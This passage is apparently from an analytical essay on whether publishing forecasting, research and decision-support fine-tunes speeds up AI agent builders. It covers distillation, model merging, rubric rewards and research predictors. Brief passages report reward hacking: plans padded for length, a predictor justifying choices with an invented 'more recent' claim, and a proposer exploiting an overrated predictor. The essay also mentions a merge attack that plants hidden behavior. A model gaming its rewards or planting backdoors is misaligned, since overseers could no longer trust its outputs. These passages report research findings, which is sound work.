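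Builders of recent forecasting and finance agents have preferred stronger general models. The AlphaBet team started from the much larger GLM-4.5-Air instead of OpenForecaster. In *Mint-Agent*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built two finance agents on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. A specialized fine-tune is a better starting point only if its extra skill helps the agent more than a newer model's general ability would.

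### Distillation

In the basic form of distillation, a published model (the teacher) answers a large set of prompts, and the builder uses its best answers for supervised fine-tuning of another model (the student). For *Mint-Agent*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions to finance problems and carried out whole research sessions. The team threw out repeated steps, wrong answers, and calculations it couldn't reproduce. The teacher and the student can have different architectures because the student learns from text.

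In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10, so training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is −1.61, and training makes it less likely. Unlike basic GRPO, this method gives each token in a response its own advantage. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute the teacher probabilities used in this calculation.

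Training another model on OpenForecaster's answers would help only some builders. OpenForecaster got most of its test questions wrong, so a builder who wants accurate forecasts would gain more by training on the recorded answers in its training data. OpenForecaster's own answers also include reasoning and a stated probability, which could save a small team a reinforcement learning run. A team whose model already forecasts better would gain little from them.

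### Adding weight changes to another model

Task arithmetic needs no training. The builder subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tune's weights and adds the difference to a target model:

changes = fine-tuned weights − original weights

merged weights = target weights + α × changes

The number α, usually between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to apply the changes. Here is the calculation for models with only three weights, where α is 1 and the target is an agent trained from the same original model:

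| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning fine-tune | 2.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Changes from reasoning training | +0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Agent | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Agent plus changes | 2.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The merged model keeps the fine-tune's change to weight 1 and the agent's change to weight 2. Agent training raised weight 3 by 0.2, but the fine-tune lowered it, and the merge leaves it below its starting value. This could damage something the agent had learned.

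*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys ways to limit this interference. One method, TIES, drops small changes and, where the rest conflict, keeps only those in the dominant direction. In the example, it would keep the −0.4 and discard the agent's +0.2, setting weight 3 to 0.1. Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

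### How much "Reasoning Vectors" shows

In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. They subtracted the supervised version's weights from the GRPO version's and added the difference, which they call a reasoning vector, to Qwen's ordinary chat model. They did this for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

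The table gives the percentage of correct answers in mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The last column gives the scores Qwen's developers reported for the same chat models in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model and test | Chat model | With vector | With vector and "Think step by step" | Chat model, Qwen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 73.2 |
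| 1.5B, HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 61.6 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 91.6 |
| 7B, HumanEval | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 84.8 |

The paper's headline gains, such as the rise from 45.1% to 50.0%, were measured with both the vector and the prompt. Zbeeb and colleagues didn't test the chat model with the prompt alone, so only the smaller gains in the "With vector" column clearly come from the vector. They ran each test once. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the vector by itself helped the smaller model solve about four more.

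The low baselines are a bigger problem. Qwen reports that the unmodified 7B model scores 91.6% on GSM8K, but here it scored only 60.3% even with both the vector and the prompt. The test setup evidently lowered the models' scores, and the vector may have recovered some of that lost performance instead of adding new ability.

When Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the vector from the smaller model, its GSM8K score fell to 33.4%. They take this as strong evidence that the vector contributes to reasoning. But they don't report subtracting random changes of the same size, which might also have lowered the score. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the paper alone is weak evidence that published weights help anyone build a modern agent.

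### Why the models must be related

Zbeeb and colleagues give three conditions for adding a vector to another model. Both models need the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart, and the same tokenizer, so that each token has the same meaning in both. They should also descend from the same pre-trained model.

Shared starting weights matter because a network's internal units have no natural order. In one model, the first unit in a layer might respond to dates and the second to names, while in another model the reverse is true. Both models can work equally well, because their later connections are swapped too. But if a builder adds one model's changes to the other, the changes meant for dates will alter the unit for names. Models that start from the same weights mostly keep their units in the same places.

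Even related models can drift too far apart. Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage from averaging two trained models:

loss of the average model − average loss of the two models ≤ (L / 8) × d²

Loss measures error, d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. This is a particular concern for reasoning models. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that models trained to write long chains of thought can end up far from their base model.

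Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) line up the models' units before adding the changes (*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*). Their method reorders the units in some layers and rotates and rescales the weights in others, bringing the target's weights as close as possible to the reference model's without changing the target's answers. They used it to transfer reasoning from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to Tulu3, which another developer had trained from the same Llama base model.

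On six difficult mathematics and reasoning tests, Tulu3 averaged 29.3%. Simply adding Nemotron's changes raised this to 63.3%, and adding them with alignment raised it to 64.4%. Nemotron itself scored 69.7%. Horoi and colleagues averaged eight runs, so this is much better evidence than *Reasoning Vectors* that task arithmetic can transfer reasoning. But a builder who only wants mathematical ability could download Nemotron, so the merge is worth doing only if it also preserves something that Tulu3 does better.

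Alignment relaxes the conditions only slightly. It helps with models that have drifted apart, but all the models in this experiment had the same architecture and ancestor. Song and Zheng still describe merging across architectures as an open problem. Two later papers on merging methods, *ResMerge* (2026) and *AgentPatch* (2026), also assume a shared base model.

### Adding a reasoning model to a coding agent

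In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that published reasoning weights can improve an agent. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 30,000 examples of coding agents at work, then added the weight changes from a reasoning model that DeepSeek published for the same base. They tested on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and averaged three runs.

| Model | Problems solved | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per problem |
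|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 44.0% | 253 | 175 |
| Reasoning model | 0.2% | 1,801 | 9 |
| Plain addition | 47.6% | 837 | 87 |
| TIES | 39.0% | 495 | 112 |
| DARE | 22.0% | 1,219 | 69 |
| M2A | 51.2% | 327 | 178 |

The reasoning model was useless as an agent, yet adding its weight changes to an agent made the agent better. Plain addition also made the agent reason three times as long at each step and take half as many steps. This slightly improved its results on software tasks but lowered its score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, from 73.3% to 66.1%.

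To protect the agent's behavior, M2A records the model's internal activity when it starts or stops reasoning or calls a tool, then removes the parts of the reasoning model's weight changes that would affect the response to this activity. Suppose the changes to two of a unit's weights are (0.3, 0.4), and the unit's inputs during a tool call are (0, 1). The changes would shift the unit's output by 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. M2A replaces them with (0.3, 0), which has no effect during tool calls but still affects the output when the first input is nonzero. M2A also adjusts the strength of the changes in each layer and skips layers where the two models' changes are least alike.

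With this method, the agent searched more before its first edit and made fewer edits overall. Its GAIA score rose to 78.8%. A similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of software problems solved from 17.6% to 23.0%. A single model trained on both coding and mathematics examples was less successful, solving 41.1%. So a builder may get more from a published reasoning model's weights than from adding mathematics data to the agent's training.

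This supports premise 2, that published parts improve agents, at least for strong mathematical reasoning models. It doesn't show that a forecasting model's changes would also improve agents, since gains in one kind of reasoning often don't carry over to another. The merged agent also remained well below the leading companies' models from late 2025 and early 2026, which solved about 80% of these problems.

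Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, had more success with tool use. They taught a model new information with supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The two stages changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, which suggests that a builder can add one set of changes without much disturbing the other. Adding the reinforcement learning changes to models trained only on the documentation for other tools raised their success rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Because those changes came from training on tool use, this is evidence that skills can be transferred between agents, but not that they can be transferred from advisers to agents.

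Developers now also use merging to build larger agents. For *Mint-Agent*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained separate experts in financial reasoning and long research tasks, merged them with TIES, and then distilled both experts into the merged model. In the nine-billion-parameter version, merging alone lost some of each expert's skill. The score on a business analysis test fell from 53.9% to 50.0%, and distillation brought it back to 53.9%. On a search test, the score fell from 72.2% to 66.7% and recovered to 69.9% after distillation.

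The same procedure produced a 27-billion-parameter agent that beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on all seven of the paper's finance benchmarks. Merging can therefore be useful for building a competitive agent, but this team made both experts from the same base model and didn't need anyone else's fine-tune. A team with enough data may not need merging either. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), ordinary training from the original model outperformed some merging methods.

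### Which agent builders can use the weights

OpenForecaster's weight changes are most useful to builders whose agents are also based on Qwen3-8B, and the *Future-as-Label* model's changes are most useful to those who use Qwen3-32B. Wang, Zhou and colleagues list SWE-Lego coding agents based on each of these models among their comparisons. The makers of those agents could try adding the forecasting changes in an afternoon, without a training run, but they would have to check that the agents still used their tools properly.

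The weight changes from fine-tuning don't fit other models, even similar ones. OpenForecaster's changes can't be added to Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights, or to Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different base model. The changes also become less useful as builders move to new base models. By August 2026, *Mint-Agent* was using Qwen3.5-9B. Builders working with any of these models can still use OpenForecaster's answers or its training questions.

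A company with a large private model can hardly use the weights. It can't add the fine-tune's weight changes to its own model, which probably has little to learn from a much smaller one. On Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast far better without special training than GLM-4.5-Air did after training with OpenForecaster's recipe. The company could still let its agent call the fine-tune as a tool, since the two models needn't be compatible, but this makes sense only if the fine-tune's forecasts are better or much cheaper. Merging with a stranger's weights also carries a security risk. Song and Zheng report that attackers can design a model to plant hidden behavior in any model it is merged with.

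Publishing the weights of an 8B or 32B fine-tune mainly helps small companies, university groups and hobbyists who build agents on the same open model, and most of the benefit ends when they switch to a newer one. The training recipe can also be used on other models, including newer ones.

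## Research and decision-support models compared with forecasters

A forecaster like OpenForecaster only reads a prompt and writes an answer, so an agent builder has to adapt its recipe before using it for other work. A research assistant that plans searches, calls tools and acts on the results is already an agent, so its published recipe is a recipe for training agents. In that case, premise 2 doesn't depend on gains carrying over from one kind of task to another. Models that predict the results of machine-learning experiments only give advice, but they raise a different concern because agents that do AI research can use that advice.

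### DR Tulu, a published research agent

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe an open-weight model, first released in November 2025, that answers research questions with long, cited reports. Like OpenForecaster, DR Tulu is a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B, but it gathers its own evidence. It can run a Google search, open a web page or look for relevant paragraphs in scientific papers, and after each result it either continues its research or writes its report. It used the paper search 90% of the time on questions about scientific literature, and web search and browsing about 55% of the time on general topics.

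The model was first trained to imitate 16,000 research sessions generated by GPT-5. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, using a version of GRPO and real tool calls. The table gives scores out of 100 on four benchmarks that require long answers.

| System | Scientific literature | Health | Scholarly questions | General topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
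| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (open, 30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu's average is 15.6 points above Tongyi's and slightly above OpenAI's. Much of both leads comes from the literature benchmark, which gives credit for citations that the other open models don't produce. On the remaining three benchmarks, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi falls to 6.8 points and OpenAI's agent scores higher than DR Tulu on all three, though two of OpenAI's scores come from samples of only 100 questions. DR Tulu's clearest advantage is price, at about $0.002 per question compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's agent.

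About two-thirds of the improvement over Qwen3-8B came from imitating GPT-5. The published sessions are therefore valuable to other builders, who can train on them without paying OpenAI. Shao and colleagues used OpenAI's models to produce the sessions and to do the grading.

The release includes the models, data and code, a library for managing search tools, and a set of tests. The training software sends each tool request as soon as the model makes it, without waiting for the other answers in the batch. This saves time when training any agent that uses tools, whatever its subject.

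DR Tulu's weights also took far more computing to produce than OpenForecaster's. The final training run used 27,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost $67,500 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, compared with $2,500 for OpenForecaster's. A small team that wants a research agent of this size can avoid that expense by downloading the weights.

### Turning a long report into a reward

A program can't compare a research report with a single right answer. Shao and colleagues used rubrics instead, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A grading model gives the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the main part of the reward is

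S = (sum of weight × grade over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the model writes two reports on how well heat pumps work in cold climates. The criteria and grades here are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives measured efficiency below −15°C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compares running costs with gas heating | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −1 | 0 | 1 |
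| Reward | | 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 | 1 / 3 = 0.33 |

GRPO then compares these two numbers like any other rewards.

Another language model writes the criteria. Before training begins, it receives search results on each question, which provide facts that the model in training may miss. During training, it also uses the reports in each group to write new criteria. Some reward useful findings that the existing rubric didn't cover, and others penalize bad habits, such as copying sources to make citations look accurate. Shao and colleagues call these evolving rubrics.

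To keep the list short, the software drops any criterion on which all the reports got the same grade, since that criterion can't affect GRPO's comparison. It keeps the criteria whose grades vary most.

The evolving criteria added at most two points to the average score. Fitting the rubric to the question also helped. In a shorter experiment, training raised the score from 54.7 to only 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, to 55.6 with rubrics written for each question without a search, and to 56.7 with rubrics written for each question after a search.

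Builders can use this reward without a frontier API. When the team replaced OpenAI's models with Qwen3-8B for both writing and applying the rubrics, 1,000 steps of training still raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the original setup.

### DeepRubric and the reuse of DR Tulu's reward

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a separate team mostly from Chinese universities, have already adapted DR Tulu's grading prompt, citation reward and scoring software to train their own research agent. They started from Qwen3-8B rather than DR Tulu's weights. This reuse is much stronger evidence for premise 1, that agent builders use what others publish, than a citation in a list of related work.

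Their main addition is a way to make training questions. Instead of writing criteria for an existing question, they collect the evidence first:

1. A language model takes a topic from Wikipedia or OpenScholar, a public collection of scientific papers, and splits it into as many as six sub-questions.
2. It splits these into narrower ones, up to three levels below the topic, and finds documents that help answer each. The resulting tree has about 54 questions on average.
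3. It selects about five of the narrowest questions, merges them into one research question and turns the evidence into about seven criteria.
4. GPT-5.1 checks that the criteria fit both the question and the evidence.

For a topic like coral bleaching, the sub-questions might cover its causes, its cost to fisheries and how damaged reefs recover. The final question would ask for a report connecting these, and the rubric would check the report for facts that the documents support.

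The team built 9,838 trees. GPT-5.1 rejected about 8% of the results and revised nearly all the others, which left 9,064 pairs of questions and rubrics. The team used 200 pairs for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for GRPO. Half of the reward came from the rubric, and the other half from formatting, citations and running enough searches.

Zhu and colleagues' agent, DeepRubric, averaged 68.3 on the non-health benchmarks in the DR Tulu table after 750 chip-hours of reinforcement learning on A100s. They compare this with 68.2 for a version of DR Tulu that had trained for 9,700 chip-hours. DR Tulu's final version, which trained for 27,000 chip-hours, averaged 69.8. DeepRubric came within 1.5 points of that with less than 3% as many chip-hours, on older chips. With twice as many training pairs, it reached 69.4.

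Zhu and colleagues report a total training budget of about $1,700, including $180 for API calls. They found a much cheaper way to use the reward that the DR Tulu team had published, and they published their method too. A small agent builder can now benefit from both, so counting only the people who downloaded DR Tulu would underestimate the spillover from its release.

The best way to write rubrics is still uncertain. In a test with the same questions and 75 steps of training, DeepRubric's own rubrics gave an average score of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the question alone and 63.3 for rubrics written after a search. Shao and colleagues, however, found that rubrics written after a search did better than those written from the question alone. A published recipe that works can save other teams from working this out themselves.

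### Why rubric rewards are easy to reuse

OpenForecaster's reward needs an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. A rubric reward needs only criteria and a model to apply them, so it also suits briefings, project plans and replies to customers. Agents do a lot of this work. A builder can't reuse DR Tulu's criteria for, say, a question about heat pumps to train a customer-service agent, but can have a language model write thousands of new ones.

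*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to research plans. Shashwat Goel, who also worked on OpenForecaster, did this work at Meta. For each of several thousand published papers, a language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria that a good plan should meet. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plans for these goals, and an unchanged copy of it graded them.

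A model can improve by grading its own plans because the grader has criteria taken from the finished paper, while the planner has only the goal. Checking a plan against a list is also easier than writing a plan. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues also report that the gains carried over between scientific fields.

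DR Tulu also provides some evidence of transfer. Its reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long reports, but its average accuracy on three tests with short factual answers rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. These tests also required searching, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer between research tasks than of transfer to software repair.

Rubric rewards can fail in ways that a simple right-or-wrong reward can't. Goel and colleagues found that plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria and grading models tend to favor length. They strictly limited the plan's length but let the model reason beforehand without a length limit. Other builders can copy this fix from the paper without the code.

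Rubric rewards existed before DR Tulu, and about 4,000 of its training questions came with rubrics from an earlier project. The DR Tulu release added ways to ground the rubric criteria in search results and update them during training, and it included software that other teams could adapt.

### Medical advice and other decision support

Models that support medical decisions can't learn by trying treatments on patients, and a patient may recover despite bad advice. Scoring the models' answers against rubrics is a practical alternative. Goel and colleagues applied their method to medical papers from an open-access archive, with the same kind of reward they used for machine learning. Training improved the plans' scores by 12% to 22% relative to the original model across medicine and recent papers from other sciences. Human experts judged only the machine-learning plans. Other language models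 graded the plans in medicine and the other sciences, so the gains may partly reflect biases in such graders.

DR Tulu also works to some extent as a medical adviser. Reinforcement learning improved its score on the health benchmark, although it wasn't trained specifically for medicine. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts on 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants, including whether a variant might be suitable for a certain therapy. DR Tulu was competitive with GPT-5 and Gemini at supporting its claims and combining sources, but its answers contained fewer of the facts the experts had listed.

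For a general agent builder, the reward is probably the most useful part of a medical model. The medical data has narrower uses, and the finance models discussed earlier mostly got worse at other subjects. A decision-support model is closer to an agent if it finds its own evidence. A model that recommends a treatment from a case summary resembles OpenForecaster, while one that looks up trials and guidelines before advising is a medical research agent, just as Mint-Agent is a finance research agent.

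### Predicting which machine-learning ideas will work

Several real tools now resemble the hypothetical experiment-ranking tool described earlier. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took 6,000 training pairs from conference papers and tested the model on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after its knowledge cutoff. The model could also search older papers for related results.

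The team presented each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning scored about 52%.

On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got 27. The system also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs from unpublished research. These samples are too small to show how large the system's advantage over experts is. But running the experiments for each unpublished idea took researchers 103 hours on average, so even a modest improvement over guessing could save a lot of work.

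GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so Wen and colleagues had no weights to publish, but their paper gave others a method to follow. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did something similar with Qwen3-8B and released a dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

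They also trained the model with reinforcement learning to explain its choices. It earned 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one, with up to 1 point added or deducted for formatting. Accuracy reached about 71%, but the explanations weren't always useful. One version learned to justify its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even when neither description mentioned a date.

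The 77.1% probably overstates how well the model would judge new research, because training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards. On newer leaderboards outside language processing, the best version scored 49%, close to GPT-5's 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, it scored 67.5%, below their system's 77%.

### When research agents use the predictions

Wen and colleagues suggested using their predictor to train systems that generate ideas. Agent builders have since tried several uses for such predictions. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes programs that train machine-learning models. A single run can take up to nine hours, so a language model first compares the candidate programs, and the agent runs only the promising ones.

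Zheng and colleagues prompted an ordinary DeepSeek model to predict which of two programs was better. It was right in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that ran only the predicted winner of each pair would keep the better program at about that rate while running half as many programs. In the full experiment, the agent reached good solutions six times as fast as one that ran everything, and it scored 6% higher. Because the model was not fine-tuned for this task, builders can get some of this benefit without a fine-tune.

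In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 497,000 programs and their outputs. Given a new program, the model predicts the error messages, training log and final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. Agents that used it scored up to 22.1% higher on average than an agent without it, and spent less time running programs. One of the paper's five search methods extends the comparisons that Zheng and colleagues published nine months earlier.

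This is the clearest case of a specialized prediction model improving agents, which called it as a separate tool. However, the training programs and the agents' tests involved the same 17 tasks, so the model may help less with unfamiliar ones.

Records of past experiments may be more valuable than the weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records that had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips to produce, or roughly $430,000 at the same assumed price. They included some of these records in language models' prompts and asked the models to rank new experiments. With the records, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Among 13 models compared, the weakest with records ranked experiments better than the strongest without them. Publishing such records would give research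 agents an expensive resource that works with whichever model they already use.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Amazon, then used predicted results as a reward. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. Testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run would take more than a million chip-hours and cost over $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict most of the results from earlier records and ran only 200 real experiments. On new tasks with standard language models, the trained model's proposals produced an average improvement more than twice as large as that from GPT-6 Sol's proposals, although 39% of the trained model's proposals made the target model worse.

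The predictor stayed useful only because the team kept updating it with new results. Without updates, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. For instance, the predictor had overrated one change to the training algorithm, and the model learned to propose that kind of change more and more often. A published predictor would have the same weakness if a builder used it unchanged as a reward. It could still help an agent choose experiments, but using it to train the agent would also require new experiments.

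Lin and colleagues used a prompted frontier model, so their work shows that the idea is useful to agent builders, but not that those builders need a published fine-tune. Still, a toolmaker who wants to avoid speeding up AI agents has more reason to hold back a model that predicts machine-learning results than one that predicts elections.

| Kind of fine-tune | Nearness to agents | Most reusable part | Strongest evidence of reuse |
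|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster of world events | Adviser; needs tools and further training | Question pipeline | The *AlphaBet* team made new questions with OpenForecaster's pipeline, but trained its agent with another recipe |
| Research assistant | Already an agent | Rubric reward and tool software | Zhu and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's grading prompt, citation reward and scoring software |
| Decision-support model | An agent only if it finds its own evidence | Rubric reward | Goel and colleagues used one method for medicine and machine learning, but within a single project |
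| Predictor of research results | Adviser that a research agent can call directly | Records of experiments | Ko and colleagues extended the comparison method of Zheng and colleagues |

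## Whether agent builders would have had the gains anyway, and how the two spillovers compare in size

Zhu and colleagues benefited from DR Tulu's publication because they could adapt its grading prompt and scoring software for their own research agent. How much they benefited depends on how long the work would have taken without it. Rubric rewards already existed, so they might have written something similar in a few weeks or borrowed it from another project. Premise 3 is that agent builders would not soon have had equivalent parts without such publication. If that is false, even widespread reuse speeds up agents very little.

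### Work that others soon overtake

Forethought's appendices on AI tools for existential security explain why it's hard to speed up an AI application for long. Companies will already have taken many of the best opportunities. If an outsider builds something that companies would have built anyway, those companies may put their effort elsewhere, and the application ends up about where it would have been. Automation may later let anyone repeat the work with little effort. New methods can also make the earlier work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

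Forethought wrote this about applications it wants to see sooner, but the same forces limit the harm from publishing one. If a better general model overtakes a forecasting fine-tune after three months, agent builders benefit from the fine-tune for at most three months.

In a 2024 Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden advises toolmakers to "avoid building stuff that others will build better." The examples include learning to train models on machine-written data and making agents that can work on longer tasks or use software designed for people, all of which companies have huge incentives to do. Finnveden also warns against methods that rely on human knowledge instead of computing power, and expects much of the work that improves forecasting in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years.

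A toolmaker who wants to publish faces a dilemma, because the good from building a fine-tune and the harm from publishing it both grow with how long it stays ahead. Both are small if it will be obsolete in three months and larger if it will stay ahead for two years. A toolmaker who tells funders that the work will last and tells critics that it will soon be obsolete needs to explain how both can be true.

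Both claims can be true if agent builders have better alternatives than the people the tool is for. Companies are competing to build better agents, so they will probably soon overtake anything a small toolmaker adds. But a mediator who needs a negotiation aid may have no other supplier. Forethought recommends looking for applications like this, which the market neglects, and for work that is slow to automate because it needs human input.

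Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* lists forecasting among the applications that probably attract enough investment already. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Investors don't need a published fine-tune to persuade them that this is worth copying. Tools for conceptual research are probably more neglected, partly because it's very hard to tell a real clarification from one that merely feels satisfying. But if a toolmaker found a reliable way to score such work, agent builders would want it too.

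The advice on making work last has a similar problem. Forethought prefers curating good datasets to improving the scaffolding for one model, because the data stays useful when the model changes. Finnveden likes automatic question generation partly because it improves as computing power grows. Both suggestions make sense, but a dataset or pipeline that outlasts today's models will also keep helping agent builders. Finished weights help both agent builders and the intended users for less time.

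Forethought's main reply to the worry about being overtaken is that a short lead can be vital if it comes at the right time. The market may also take a year or two to catch up, and an early gain can make further improvements easier. Finnveden adds that people who work on a short-lived project may learn skills that help them improve later models.

But a short lead could matter just as much for agents. If three months of better forecasting would help governments agree on rules for AI, three months of faster agent development could leave them less time to do so. A toolmaker who relies on this reply therefore has to argue that the release helps its intended users more than it helps agent builders during those months.

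Published recipes may also save less time as AI does more of the research and programming. Forethought expects that anyone willing to spend enough on computing will then be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. A recipe that would save a team three months of work today might then save it a few days. Forethought still favors investing before the tools become trivially cheap, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal when progress is fast.

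### How soon others had the same forecasting methods

The basic idea behind OpenForecaster was public 16 months before the model came out. In August 2024, Finnveden described training forecasters on questions that one AI writes about the next day's newspaper and another AI settles after reading it. Finnveden mainly doubted whether the models of the time were good enough to make this easy. Levy's thesis appeared two months before OpenForecaster, and *Future-as-Label* followed within weeks of the model's release.

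If everything in the OpenForecaster release had stayed private, agent builders would have had a similar training method almost immediately. They might have waited longer for a free question pipeline, since Lightning Rod Labs sells access to its own. Premise 3 can therefore be false for the reward but true for the pipeline, although both came in the same release.

By mid-2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the leading AI forecasters were mostly frontier models with added software (scaffolding) to guide their research. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* cover a tournament for forecasting bots that ran from January to April 2026. The ten best outside entrants who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. Metaculus also entered bots that gave various models the same short prompt, and the best of these came 18th out of 173.

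The added software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to an estimate that many people repeat. It comes from Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). In a tournament in fall 2025, the top five bots with such software beat the plain model by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares forecasters with one another. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, which gives

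5 / 0.9 ≈ 6 months

11 / 0.9 ≈ 12 months

and nine months is the middle of that range. The calculation assumes steady progress and uses only five bots, so the range is more informative than the single number. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the estimate was itself about nine months old by mid-2026, and several people in the field thought it was too low.

The estimate concerns software around a model, so it shows that builders have another way to improve forecasts, but not how far ahead a fine-tune can get. Some of that software is already public, including the code for nostreambot, an open-source bot that came 11th in the spring tournament. But nostreambot runs on frontier models, which is consistent with Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), which says the nine-month gain comes "only on top of the right model". A builder who wants to avoid frontier APIs can't get the same result just by copying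 the code.

A small forecasting fine-tune offers little to a builder who uses frontier models. Metaculus concluded that such training can bring small open-weight models close to the previous generation of closed models, but that no published example had matched the best frontier models of its time. An experimental fine-tune of GPT-OSS-120B by the forecasting company Mantic did match Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the test used past questions, not a live tournament.

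Averaging forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes, so even a weaker fine-tune can be useful. In Mantic's experiments, the best combination of four models was its own fine-tune with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Published weights could help a builder who already has better models, but Mantic hadn't used this combination live, and a builder could also get some variety by adding another company's model.

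Builders who use only open-weight models have fewer alternatives, but they may not have to wait long for better ones. In the spring tournament, with the same prompt and news source, the open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2 scored 7.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 11.3. At 0.9 points a month, that gap equals four to five months of progress. The likely ranges are 3.8 to 10.6 for DeepSeek and 7.2 to 15.5 for GPT-5.1, so the true gap could be close to zero. DeepSeek also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 at its standard reasoning setting. This is only one open model on one kind of task, but it suggests that open models lag by months rather than years in forecasting.

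Toolmakers will probably overestimate how long their models will stay useful. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. A toolmaker who made the same mistake would overestimate both the good a fine-tune does and how much it helps agents.

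### What frontier companies make or buy for themselves

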